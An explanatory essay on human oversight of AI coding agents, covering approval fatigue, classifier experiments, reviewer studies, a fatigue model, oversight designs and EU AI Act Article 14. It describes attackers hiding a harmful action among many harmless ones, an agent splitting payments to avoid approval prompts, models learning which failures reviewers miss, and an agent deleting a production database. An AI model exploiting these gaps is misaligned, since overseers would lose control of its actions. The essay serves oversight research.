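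Researchers could learn much more from the documents that reviewers reject. Suppose 1 per cent of these actually meet the disclosure test, and a reform halves that share. An independent lawyer who judged documents accurately could detect the difference by reading about 4,700 rejected before the reform and 4,700 rejected after it, chosen at random across many cases. At a minute per document, this would take roughly 160 hours.

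## People approving the actions of coding agents, in tests and in a model of limited attention

A coding agent is an AI agent that writes and changes software. It can edit files and run commands on the user's computer, and a bad command can delete work or send private data to a stranger. Many coding agents therefore show an approval prompt before a risky action. In the manual mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the user must allow or refuse most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to the company's *Choose a permission mode*.

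A person who must approve each risky action before a coding agent takes it has, in principle, closer supervision than any disclosure team had. But a session can produce hundreds of prompts, nearly all for harmless commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people scrutinize requests less as they accumulate.

People may approve a command because they are tired, in a hurry, unable to tell what it does, or never meant to read the prompts closely. Shorter sessions would help a tired reviewer but not one who doesn't understand the command.

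### One dangerous command among routine prompts

In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans. In auto mode, a second AI model, called a classifier, decides whether to allow an action. When the classifier blocks something, the agent usually looks for a safer method or asks the user.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supported the change with an experiment on 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor. They worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for which behaviour. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

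The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6 per cent), and the classifier blocked 937 (89 per cent). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused only six that the classifier allowed. The other two figures in the table follow by subtraction.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
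| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

Adding the testers' decisions to the classifier's would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. If the testers had been as good at spotting the 116 commands the classifier missed as they were at spotting the rest, they would have refused about 17 of them. They refused six, so the commands the classifier missed were probably harder for people to spot too.

The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. This large fall explains few of the misses. If all 1,053 testers had done as well as those who saw the command early, they would have refused about 179 commands, only 36 more than they did, and still missed about 874.

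Fatigue may not explain the whole fall. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic does not say whether it placed the command at random. If it did not, testers who approved everything quickly might have been more likely to reach 50 prompts before seeing it.

It is also hard to say how the testers compare with developers at work. They may have been careless because they had nothing of their own to lose, or more careful because they knew about the evaluation. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers or the classifier refused safe commands in this experiment, and a reviewer who refused everything would have caught all 1,053. In the March article, however, Anthropic reported that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 real actions by agents its employees were using, so it probably didn't score well just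 by blocking everything.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result because it sells Claude Code and published the experiment to justify a product change. In the same article, it reported that business customers who use auto mode propose about 25 per cent more code changes. The experiment also used clearly dangerous commands, which may suit a classifier better than borderline ones. When Anthropic tested an earlier version on 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, the classifier missed 17 per cent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks and found a much higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported, partly because some file edits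 never went to the classifier.

Even so, these objections cannot easily account for the whole gap between 13.6 and 89 per cent. Even if developers were three times as careful with their own code as the testers were, they would still approve most of the dangerous commands. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about the announcement, the software developer Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval but points out that it still let through 11 per cent of the dangerous commands.

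Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the flagged sessions in manual mode, 6.3 per cent contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

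### Why a 97 per cent approval rate proves little

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, and takes this as a sign that many users approve prompts without reading them. They may well do so, but the approval rate alone is poor evidence of it.

Suppose an agent asks permission for 1,000 actions and ten are harmful. A perfect reviewer would approve the other 990, or 99 per cent. A reviewer who approves 97 per cent refuses 30 actions, which could include all ten harmful ones or none of them. The approval rate alone therefore doesn't show whether the reviewer is catching harmful actions.

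OpenAI's figures for its coding agent, Codex, show that approval rates can be high even without reviewer fatigue. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a snapshot of 10,000 actions. An automated reviewer received 720 of them and approved 713, or 99 per cent. The reviewer may have made mistakes, but nobody could detect them from that percentage.

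Anthropic adds that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code proposes, which suggests that they read some of what it shows them. But people can reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach, and they usually have less reason to reject a command that lists the files in a folder.

The settings people choose are better evidence that they find the prompts tiresome. In June 2026, 43 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules such as one allowing any Python program to run without a prompt, which permits almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against reading such behaviour as trust, because repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep the work moving.

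Prompts can also be impossible to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of coding agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt did not give the user enough information. For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the command will do whatever the script contains. All the reports describe failures, so they can't show how often approval works. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed approval designs and found that most prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line, the presentation that gives the user the least information. Even a careful reader could do little with such a prompt, just as the Serco defence could do little with three vague schedule entries.

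### Eighteen prompts in plain language

People did much better when the prompts were few and clear. For *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant that handled email, travel and purchases. The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its task, and seven went beyond it, such as reading the user's private messages. Every prompt described the action in plain language.

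The 34 participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6 per cent of the seven unrequested ones, over four times the rate in Anthropic's experiment. They took about 142 seconds in total, or eight seconds per prompt, so their higher rate did not come from studying each prompt at length.

The two results are not directly comparable. More than a third of Yan's prompts were for unrequested actions, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session. People may miss more when what they are looking for is rare, as researchers suspect happens in document review. Yan's unrequested actions were also milder, and some were arguably helpful. Of the 34 participants, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling.

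Yan also tested whether people do better with fewer prompts. A second group of 44 people saw only ten of the 18 prompts, because a model had already approved eight of the necessary actions. The ten included all seven unrequested actions, but this group blocked only 53.9 per cent of those seven, a slightly smaller share than the group that saw all 18 prompts.

A third group of 35 people set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then saw about 11 prompts each and blocked only 40 per cent of the unrequested actions, mostly because they approved the others when asked. Yan added some people to this group later without random assignment, but the results were similar for those originally assigned at random.

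It is unclear why the rule-writers were more permissive, though they may have felt that they had already dealt with the risk. Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, so asking them would not have revealed the difference. These results are evidence against the idea that cutting the number of prompts is enough to make people careful. They are weak evidence about fatigue in long sessions, because 18 prompts are unlikely to tire anyone.

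### Confident programmers who missed silent defects

Approving commands is only part of overseeing a coding agent, since an agent can follow every permission rule and still write faulty code. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well 36 people who knew at least basic Python judged finished work.

Each participant used a coding agent to complete six short programming tasks. They could read the code, change it, test it or question the agent about it. The code had to pass automatic checks before they handed it over, but they were warned in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functions. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In another two, it contained an error that made the checks fail. In the remaining two, it contained a silent defect, an error that the checks did not expose.

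Participants fixed the defect in 28 of the 71 tasks that had silent defects and recorded outcomes. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at four or five out of five. They were almost as confident when they had missed a defect as when they had fixed one. Blair and Maron's lawyers were similarly overconfident in thinking that their searches had found most of the relevant documents.

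Few participants simply trusted the agent. In most of the failures, they made some further check, but not one that could reveal the defect.

| What happened in the 43 failures | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The participant ran only the required checks | 6 |
| The participant made general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| The participant tested for a different problem | 5 |
| A test revealed the defect, but the participant did not recognise it | 5 |
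| The participant recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

In one task, the agent had to write code that kept a running total of a customer's charges. The faulty version ignored refunds. Neither the supplied example nor a test with a cancelled charge necessarily revealed this, but a participant who entered a charge of 10 followed by a refund of 10 would have seen a total of 10 instead of zero. To think of that test, they had to go back to the requirements and look for any that nobody had checked.

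Some participants asked the agent to check its own code or write the tests. This can help if the person understands what the tests cover. Otherwise it resembles the Allan case, in which several people asked the same officer whether his search had been thorough.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the silent defects they fixed and 5.8 minutes on those they missed. When they fixed a defect, they also spent more of that time without typing, perhaps reading or thinking. Measuring supervision by keystrokes would therefore have favoured the wrong people. Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful than their confidence, averaging 4.1 out of five when they fixed the defect and 3.5 when they missed it.

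Programming skill seemed to matter more than familiarity with agents. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent, although one group had only six people and the other seven. People who often used AI agents did no better than those who rarely did.

Fatigue probably doesn't explain these failures, because participants improved during the session. They fixed 28 per cent of the silent defects in the first three tasks and 51 per cent in the last three. Between the two rounds, they saw how their first solutions had performed. They were no more likely to make extra checks in the second round, but they chose better ones. The feedback may have helped, or they may have improved with practice.

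A visible error may also have briefly made people more careful. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with a visible error, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues treat this as suggestive because the second figure comes from six people.

People might catch more or fewer defects in ordinary work than they did in the experiment. One in three tasks contained a silent defect, so participants had more reason to be suspicious than most users do. But they had no stake in the code, and one said the tasks felt too unimportant to deserve much effort. The result also depended heavily on the defect. Participants fixed 75 per cent of the billing errors but only 8 per cent of the errors in the hardest task.

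### A reviewer who tires with each request

If each request uses up some of a person's attention, asking about more actions could make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, June 2026) models this effect. In the model, a program called a guard gives every action a risk score from 0 to 100. The guard allows actions below a chosen threshold and escalates the rest to a person for a decision. Lowering the threshold escalates more actions.

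The chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action depends on how many requests they have already handled. If *ℓ* is that number and *C* is the number they can handle before they begin to tire, the chance is

*r*(*ℓ*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*)).

With *C* set at 25, the reviewer catches everything for the first 25 requests. The chance of detection then falls by two percentage points per request, to 60 per cent after 45 requests and a minimum of 20 per cent after 65.

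Dangerous actions can therefore get through if the guard escalates too few actions and allows dangerous ones itself, or if it escalates so many that the reviewer tires and approves dangerous ones. Turan ran the model on 125 actions, 83 of which counted as dangerous, to find what share the guard should escalate to let the fewest dangerous ones through.

| Requests before tiring (*C*) | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at the best share | Dangerous actions let through if the guard escalates everything |
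|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every row, escalating everything was worse than escalating about two-thirds of the actions. In the model, an attacker could also exploit fatigue by hiding one harmful action among many harmless ones. If *C* is 25 and the guard escalates 88 per cent of harmless actions, then after 50 harmless actions the reviewer has handled about 44 requests and approves the harmful action about 40 per cent of the time. If the guard escalates only 26 per cent, the attacker needs about 100 harmless actions before the reviewer starts to tire.

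Turan acknowledges that the paper models fatigue and does not measure it in people, and presents the result as a reason to run a study with human reviewers. The formula assumes that people get steadily worse after a certain point, so the poor result from escalating everything is expected. The simulated reviewer never recovers, even after a break, and never learns from a mistake. Two-thirds of the test actions were dangerous, whereas real agents mostly take safe ones. The paper is useful for showing how the trade-off works, but its percentages are not forecasts.

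### Ten harmful actions in 1,000

Whether a more cautious guard stops more harmful actions depends on how many more of them it escalates and how far the reviewer's catch rate falls, as an invented example with fewer harmful actions shows. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, ten of them harmful. One guard escalates 50 actions, including eight of the harmful ones, and the reviewer catches 80 per cent of those eight. On average, this stops 6.4 harmful actions, and 3.6 go ahead. A more cautious guard escalates 500 actions, including all ten harmful ones, but the reviewer is now so tired that they catch only 30 per cent of the ten. On average, this stops three harmful actions, and seven go ahead.

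Having fewer requests helps only if the guard chooses them well. The table adds a guard that picks 50 actions at random. It also repeats the first two cases with the refusal rates from Anthropic's experiment, 17 per cent for a fresh reviewer and 5 per cent for a tired one.

| Actions escalated | Harmful ones among them | Share the reviewer catches | Harmful actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, chosen well | 8 | 80% | 6.4 |
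| 500 | 10 | 30% | 3 |
| 50, chosen at random | 0.5 on average | 80% | 0.4 |
| 50, chosen well | 8 | 17% | 1.4 |
| 500 | 10 | 5% | 0.5 |

The selective guard must include at least four of the ten harmful actions among its 50, a recall of 40 per cent, to beat the cautious guard's three. The reviewer never sees the harmful actions this guard leaves out, just as a disclosure team never reads documents that the search terms missed.

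With Anthropic's rates, the selective guard still does better, but more than eight of the ten harmful actions go ahead. Reducing the number of requests helps little if even a fresh reviewer approves most dangerous commands. Clearer prompts might help more, although nobody has tested Yan's plain descriptions in long coding sessions.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) also simulated reviewers who become more likely to approve with each prompt. Which approval policy worked best depended on how quickly the reviewers were assumed to tire. The paper also describes how, when the rules set no limit on total spending, an agent could split a large payment into small ones that never triggered a prompt, so no reviewer could have stopped it.

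Researchers could measure fatigue directly by giving every tester 200 prompts and placing one dangerous command at a random point. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 17 to 5 per cent between two points, they would need about 105 testers at each. Testing five points from the start of the session to the end would take about 525 people, half the number Anthropic hired.

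## Applying the trial record to the supervision of AI agents

Disclosure teams and supervisors of AI agents both judge a selection from a record that is too long to read in full. But agents differ from seized documents in several ways, some of which make supervision harder and some easier.

### Where agents differ from documents

Unlike a seized email, an AI agent may change in response to how people review it, because developers often train models on human feedback. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that this training could weaken oversight. A tired reviewer quickly approves fluent, confident summaries. If developers treat those approvals as signs of good work, training will make such summaries more common, and reviewers will find it harder to spot problems. A model could also learn which failures reviewers tend to miss. The paper does not measure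 how often these effects occur.

Unlike the documents in the trials, the people reacted to scrutiny. SFO staff backdated performance forms when a manager insisted on them, and the G4S team sent its managers optimistic reports. An agent that summarises its own work is more like the G4S team than a document, so its supervisor needs a way to check the summary against the log.

Prosecutors also had more time to correct mistakes than an agent's supervisor has. Liam Allan's barrister read the messages after his trial had begun, and they still cleared him. An agent can do permanent damage in seconds. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, mentions a coding agent that deleted a live production database. If an agent acts every two seconds, it will take 15 more actions while its supervisor spends half a minute on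 one. Irreversible actions need a check beforehand, because a later review can show what happened but can't undo it.

Most agents also have no equivalent of a defence lawyer. In the Allan, Serco and Unaoil cases, the defence found or pursued material that the prosecution had not handed over. The user of an agent usually wants the work finished, and the people whom a mistake would harm, such as customers whose data leaks, may never see the log. Even if an agent's work is checked as carefully as the evidence in a trial, more mistakes will probably go unnoticed.

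Software can record an agent's commands automatically, whereas the SFO's chief investigator made no note of about 27 contacts in the Unaoil case. Supervisors can also search the log again once they know what to look for. But a complete log can still be hard to understand. Reid and colleagues point out that when several agents share a task, no single log contains all the reasoning behind a decision. An agent's written reasoning may also differ from how it reached the decision.

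AI reviewers can add capacity, but they may share the agent's blind spots or one another's. Suppose a classifier misses 11 of every 100 dangerous commands, as Anthropic's did. A second, equally good classifier whose errors were independent would miss only about one of those 11. A second copy of the same classifier would probably miss nearly all of them, much as four people in the Allan case relied on one officer's search and so added nothing. Organisations can measure this overlap by giving two reviewers the same test commands and counting those that both miss.

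Mitchell and colleagues or Reid and colleagues propose most of the designs below, but neither group measures how the designs affect people supervising agents. The experiments on coding agents provide some indirect evidence.

### Reviewing plans instead of single actions

An agent can write out its plan before it starts, so the reviewer makes one decision instead of fifty. It can also prepare related changes as a batch and show them before they take effect, which lets the reviewer see how they fit together.

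Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single commands, which suggests that they read plans more closely. But an agent may not do what its plan describes. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. In the G4S case, the team had a sensible strategy for its case drive in 2019, and a reviewer would have had good reason to approve it, but the team then listed the whole drive as one item.

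Someone must therefore compare the plan with the log, and software can do much of this. If an agent planned to edit three files and tries to edit a fourth, the software can pause the agent and ask the user. This works for narrow plans but is much less useful for a plan like "fix the billing system", because almost any action could count as part of it.

### Escalating only consequential actions

Reid and colleagues would let automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions. People would decide on actions that are irreversible, unfamiliar or likely to have a large effect, and on those that reach outside the organisation.

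This saves time but doesn't guarantee better decisions, since Yan's participants didn't catch a larger share of unrequested actions when they saw fewer prompts. It also depends on recognising which actions are consequential. Two reviewers in the Serco case marked the crucial minute as relevant but not as potentially disclosable, so nothing led anyone to look at it again.

A partial remedy is to escalate some kinds of action every time. Prosecutors receive copies of crime reports and witnesses' earlier accounts whatever the disclosure officer thinks of them. An organisation could require approval before an agent deletes a backup or sends data to a new outside address. The list should be short, because the Home Office found that the rule on crime reports and similar items created a lot of redaction work. Any spending limit should apply to the total, so that an agent can't avoid it by splitting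 up a large payment.

### Planting known test items

An organisation can plant harmless imitations of dangerous requests among the real requests and count how many the reviewer refuses. Mitchell and colleagues call these imitations canaries and suggest that missing one could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining for the reviewer.

Anthropic's experiment on paid testers used the same method of planting dangerous commands. The testers refused few of them, which Anthropic could not have learned from approval rates. This is good evidence that planted items can measure supervision, but not that they improve it. They might improve it if seeing dangerous-looking requests more often makes reviewers more attentive.

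It takes time to estimate a single reviewer's catch rate precisely. Suppose one prompt in 100 is a test and the reviewer handles 200 prompts a day. After ten working days, they have seen 20 tests. If they caught 12, the 95 per cent confidence interval for their true catch rate is about 36 to 81 per cent. Ten reviewers would see 200 tests in the same period, and if they caught 120, the interval for the team would be about 53 to 67 per cent.

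The trials support this design fairly strongly. A few planted documents could have exposed the punctuation fault in the G4S searches on the first day. Planted items are also harder to fake than the SFO's performance forms.

However, planted items only test for failures that somebody has thought of. Reid and colleagues suggest also using past cases, which one group judges with plenty of time. The organisation would then compare those answers with what reviewers catch under their normal workload. Mitchell and colleagues warn that managers could use the scores for workplace surveillance. A reviewer who fears punishment for missing a test item could refuse anything unusual, so the organisation should also count how many safe requests each reviewer refuses.

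### Rotating reviewers

Rotation gives reviewers a rest from approving requests and can also preserve their skills. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation", in which operators lose the skills they need to step in because the machine does most of the work. Mitchell and colleagues therefore suggest that reviewers regularly do the underlying task without AI. They also discuss the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions.

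Anthropic's testers did worse late in a session, but even early on they approved about five in six dangerous commands, so rotating reviewers could not have solved the problem alone. The case for preserving skills looks better, because in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment advanced programmers fixed far more silent defects than beginners did, while frequent use of AI agents made no difference.

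The G4S case shows the danger of moving people too often, because each new disclosure officer had to learn the case. The Balli team also lost disclosure officers, but it kept the same case controller throughout. An organisation could likewise rotate the people who answer approval prompts while keeping one person in charge who knows the project. Shifts should not be too short either, because a new reviewer who needs 15 minutes to catch up would spend a quarter of a one-hour shift doing so, but only about 6 per cent of a four-hour one.

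### Separating reviewers from those who gain by approval

The person approving a coding agent's actions is often the person who wants the code. Mitchell and colleagues would give the decision to someone who does not benefit from the result and has no output targets.

Reviewers with no stake in the work can still miss problems. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands even though they were not working on their own projects. In the trials, the people who found the missing material usually had a reason to look for it. Allan's barrister found the crucial messages within about a day, whereas the prosecutors had accepted the officer's word, even though they worked for a different organisation from the police.

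A separate reviewer therefore needs direct access to the log and a reason to search it. An organisation could assign one person to find the agent's most harmful action each week and reward them for the real problems they find. That person would still need to understand the work. The Unaoil and Serco teams both included barristers from outside the SFO, but the material stayed undisclosed in both cases.

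### Logging how items were selected

Agent logs usually record what the agent did. Supervisors also need to know which actions the software showed to a person, which it allowed automatically, and which version of the rules it applied. Without this information, nobody can tell whether a reviewer approved a harmful action or never saw it.

The trials support this design most strongly. The officer in the Allan case kept no record of his search, and the G4S team's disclosure log had no entries for 2021. When the SFO reviewed 66 cases with convictions, its staff first had to work out how each team had built its searches. Those records depended on busy people remembering to write them. Software can log selection automatically, so the same failure should be easier to avoid.

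The log should use separate entries for "a person approved this", "a rule allowed this" and "nobody answered in time". This would avoid the ambiguity of the unset tags in the Serco case.

A record of the selection also lets someone test what the software left out. In OpenAI's snapshot of Codex, 9,280 of the 10,000 actions never went to the automated reviewer. If a person read a random sample of 300 of these and found nothing harmful, they could say with 95 per cent confidence that at most 1 per cent were harmful. That could still mean about 93 harmful actions, so a larger sample of the riskier kinds, such as commands that delete files, would also be worthwhile.

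### Independent audit

An auditor re-examines past decisions without relying on the people who made them. Mitchell and colleagues suggest comparing an agent's summaries with its raw logs. Reid and colleagues propose testing reviewers by giving them a finished piece of work and asking them to reconstruct what happened, why, and where someone could have intervened. The organisation then measures how accurate the reviewers were and how long they took.

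HMCPSI thought an independent review after the Serco collapse would probably have found the problems in the G4S case in time. This is an informed opinion, but the inspectors already knew the outcome when they formed it. An audit can also come too early, as a review before charge would have done for the faulty G4S schedule. It can also rely on interviews instead of case files, as HMCPSI's follow-up inspection of the SFO did.

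An auditor of agents should therefore choose which sessions to examine, and should read the raw logs. Audits also go out of date when a developer updates the model or a user changes the permission rules, so an annual audit could describe a system that no longer exists.

### Limiting output to what people can review

An organisation can slow its agents down instead of asking reviewers to keep up. Reid and colleagues propose a maximum workload for each reviewer that depends on how risky the decisions are. The organisation would track how long requests wait, how long reviewers spend on them and how many planted errors they catch. If the workload passed the limit, the organisation would delay or pause low-priority agents, or add reviewers.

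Suppose a reviewer needs two minutes to make a proper decision and can review for six hours a day. That allows 180 decisions a day. If each agent escalates 12 actions a day, one reviewer can supervise 15 agents. An organisation with 40 agents would need three reviewers, or would have to pause 25 agents if it had only one.

Turan's model gives some theoretical support for a limit, but its numbers are assumptions, so each organisation would need to set its own limit using tests with planted items. The G4S backlog grew because work arrived almost as fast as the team could finish it, and a limit would prevent that. Unlike the SFO, which could not shrink the collection it had already seized, an organisation can decide how many agents to run. It will be tempted to raise the limit when a deadline approaches, just as the Balli team cut back its quality assurance because of an approaching deadline.

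A limit also does not prevent poor judgement. Three barristers had time to read the Serco minute, and the SFO still failed to disclose it.

### The 722 manuscripts and what a computer could check

People can supervise much more output if a computer can check part of it. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by a model it had not made public. They covered 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). If an expert needed 40 hours to check each paper, checking them all would take one person about 29,000 hours, or 18 years.

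About 45 per cent of the papers came with code in Lean, a programming language in which mathematicians can write proofs for a computer to check. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier steps or from accepted assumptions. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promised more such code. If the Lean code fully covered those papers, the reading time would fall to about ten years.

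The next day OpenAI withdrew three papers. One had a sign error that broke its argument, and the other two relied on a construction that the error also invalidated. None of the three had Lean code. OpenAI had warned that results without it might contain errors, according to *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026).

The withdrawals alone are weak evidence that Lean helps. They came from a single error, and 55 per cent of the papers had no code, so the error was more likely than not to fall among those papers by chance. The better reason to trust Lean is that it would reject a step that depended on the wrong sign.

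Lean also makes OpenAI's choice of what to publish less important, because a correct Lean proof remains correct however many other attempts failed. Screening alone could let errors through. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems. If the model had produced a wrong but plausible proof for each of the roughly 3,600 problems without a published result, and OpenAI's screening had mistakenly accepted 1 per cent of them, the company would have published 36 wrong results.

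People still have to check what the computer has proved. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives the example of a version of Fermat's Last Theorem which states that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for natural numbers when *n* is at least 3. This looks right, but Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false and Lean would reject any proof of it. A mistake that makes the statement too weak is more dangerous. If someone accidentally limited it to *n* = 4, a case that Fermat himself proved, Lean would accept a correct proof of a much weaker result.

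Some of OpenAI's code had a gap of this kind, though the company had not claimed otherwise. For about 38 of the 290 results with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. A reader who saw the Lean code alongside the paper could easily assume that Lean had checked the conjecture. According to Xena, nobody has yet systematically tested how well the code in this release matches the papers, although there is no reason to expect the tests to fail.

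| What someone needs to know | How they can find out |
|---|---|
| Does each step follow? | Lean checks this |
| Does the code run? | Anyone can try, if they have a powerful enough computer |
| Does the proof contain gaps or extra assumptions? | Lean can list them, and a person judges whether they are acceptable |
| Does the Lean statement match the paper's claim? | A person has to read both |
| Is the result important, and does the paper explain it well? | Mathematicians have to decide |

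Even running the code can be difficult. When Anthropic produced 13 million lines of Lean proving Fermat's Last Theorem, the blog's author ran out of memory trying to run them and had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, about an earlier OpenAI release, explains the third row. A programmer can leave a placeholder where part of a proof should be, or add the difficult step as an assumption instead of proving it. Lean has also had a bug that could have let it accept a false proof.

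Still, this can save a lot of reading time. The company Axiom used AI to produce a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. The file with the statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, but only about 5,600 of them contain the definitions that a person must check. At a minute a line, reading those would take about 93 hours, compared with about 4,200 for all the code.

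Experts can also check the statement before the model starts. For Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdos*, a benchmark of open problems, people first write each conjecture in Lean, and the model must prove or disprove exactly that statement. No one has to check afterward whether the code matches the claim, although someone must still write the conjecture correctly.

In December 2026, OpenAI posted six papers arguing against the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. Roughly, the conjecture is that every smooth space with the same basic shape as a four-dimensional sphere is also equivalent to that sphere for the purposes of calculus. One counterexample is enough to disprove it. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) cites a build report in which Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample. The papers also make broader claims, including that there are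 infinitely many counterexamples, so readers have to notice which claims the accepted proof covers.

Agents' work rarely comes with such a strong check. A computer can confirm that an agent changed no files outside one folder, or that a set of payments adds up. It can also run tests on new code, but the silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment passed the required tests because nobody had written a test for them. Writing the tests before the agent starts would help in the same way as writing the conjecture first. The disclosure test is much harder to turn into a computer check, because applying it requires judging what might reasonably help a defendant.

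### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, these include systems used in biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, and some systems built into regulated products. An agent that screens job applicants would probably be covered, but an ordinary coding agent usually would not.

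Makers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. According to the text on activeMind.legal, the people overseeing a system must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand its abilities and limits, monitor it for problems, interpret its output, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a system produces. Other parts of the article require that they can override and stop the system.

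These requirements do not apply yet. A law published in July 2026 postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems in the listed fields, and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products.

The right to stop a system would have helped the SFO's lawyers in the Unaoil case, who had foreseen the problem but had little authority to act. Awareness of automation bias is a weaker safeguard, because people can misjudge how well they are checking. Participants in Yan's study felt strongly in control whether they caught many unrequested actions or few.

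Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, according to the text published by DATUREX. The second check adds nothing if the second person simply accepts the first person's answer, as happened in the Allan case. EU or national law can waive the two-person rule for police, migration, border control and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate.

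For other high-risk systems, Article 14 sets no limit on how many decisions one person may oversee and no minimum share of errors they must catch. A company could explain automation bias to a reviewer, give them a stop button and then send them 500 requests a day. Regulators and courts would have to decide whether that counted as effective oversight.
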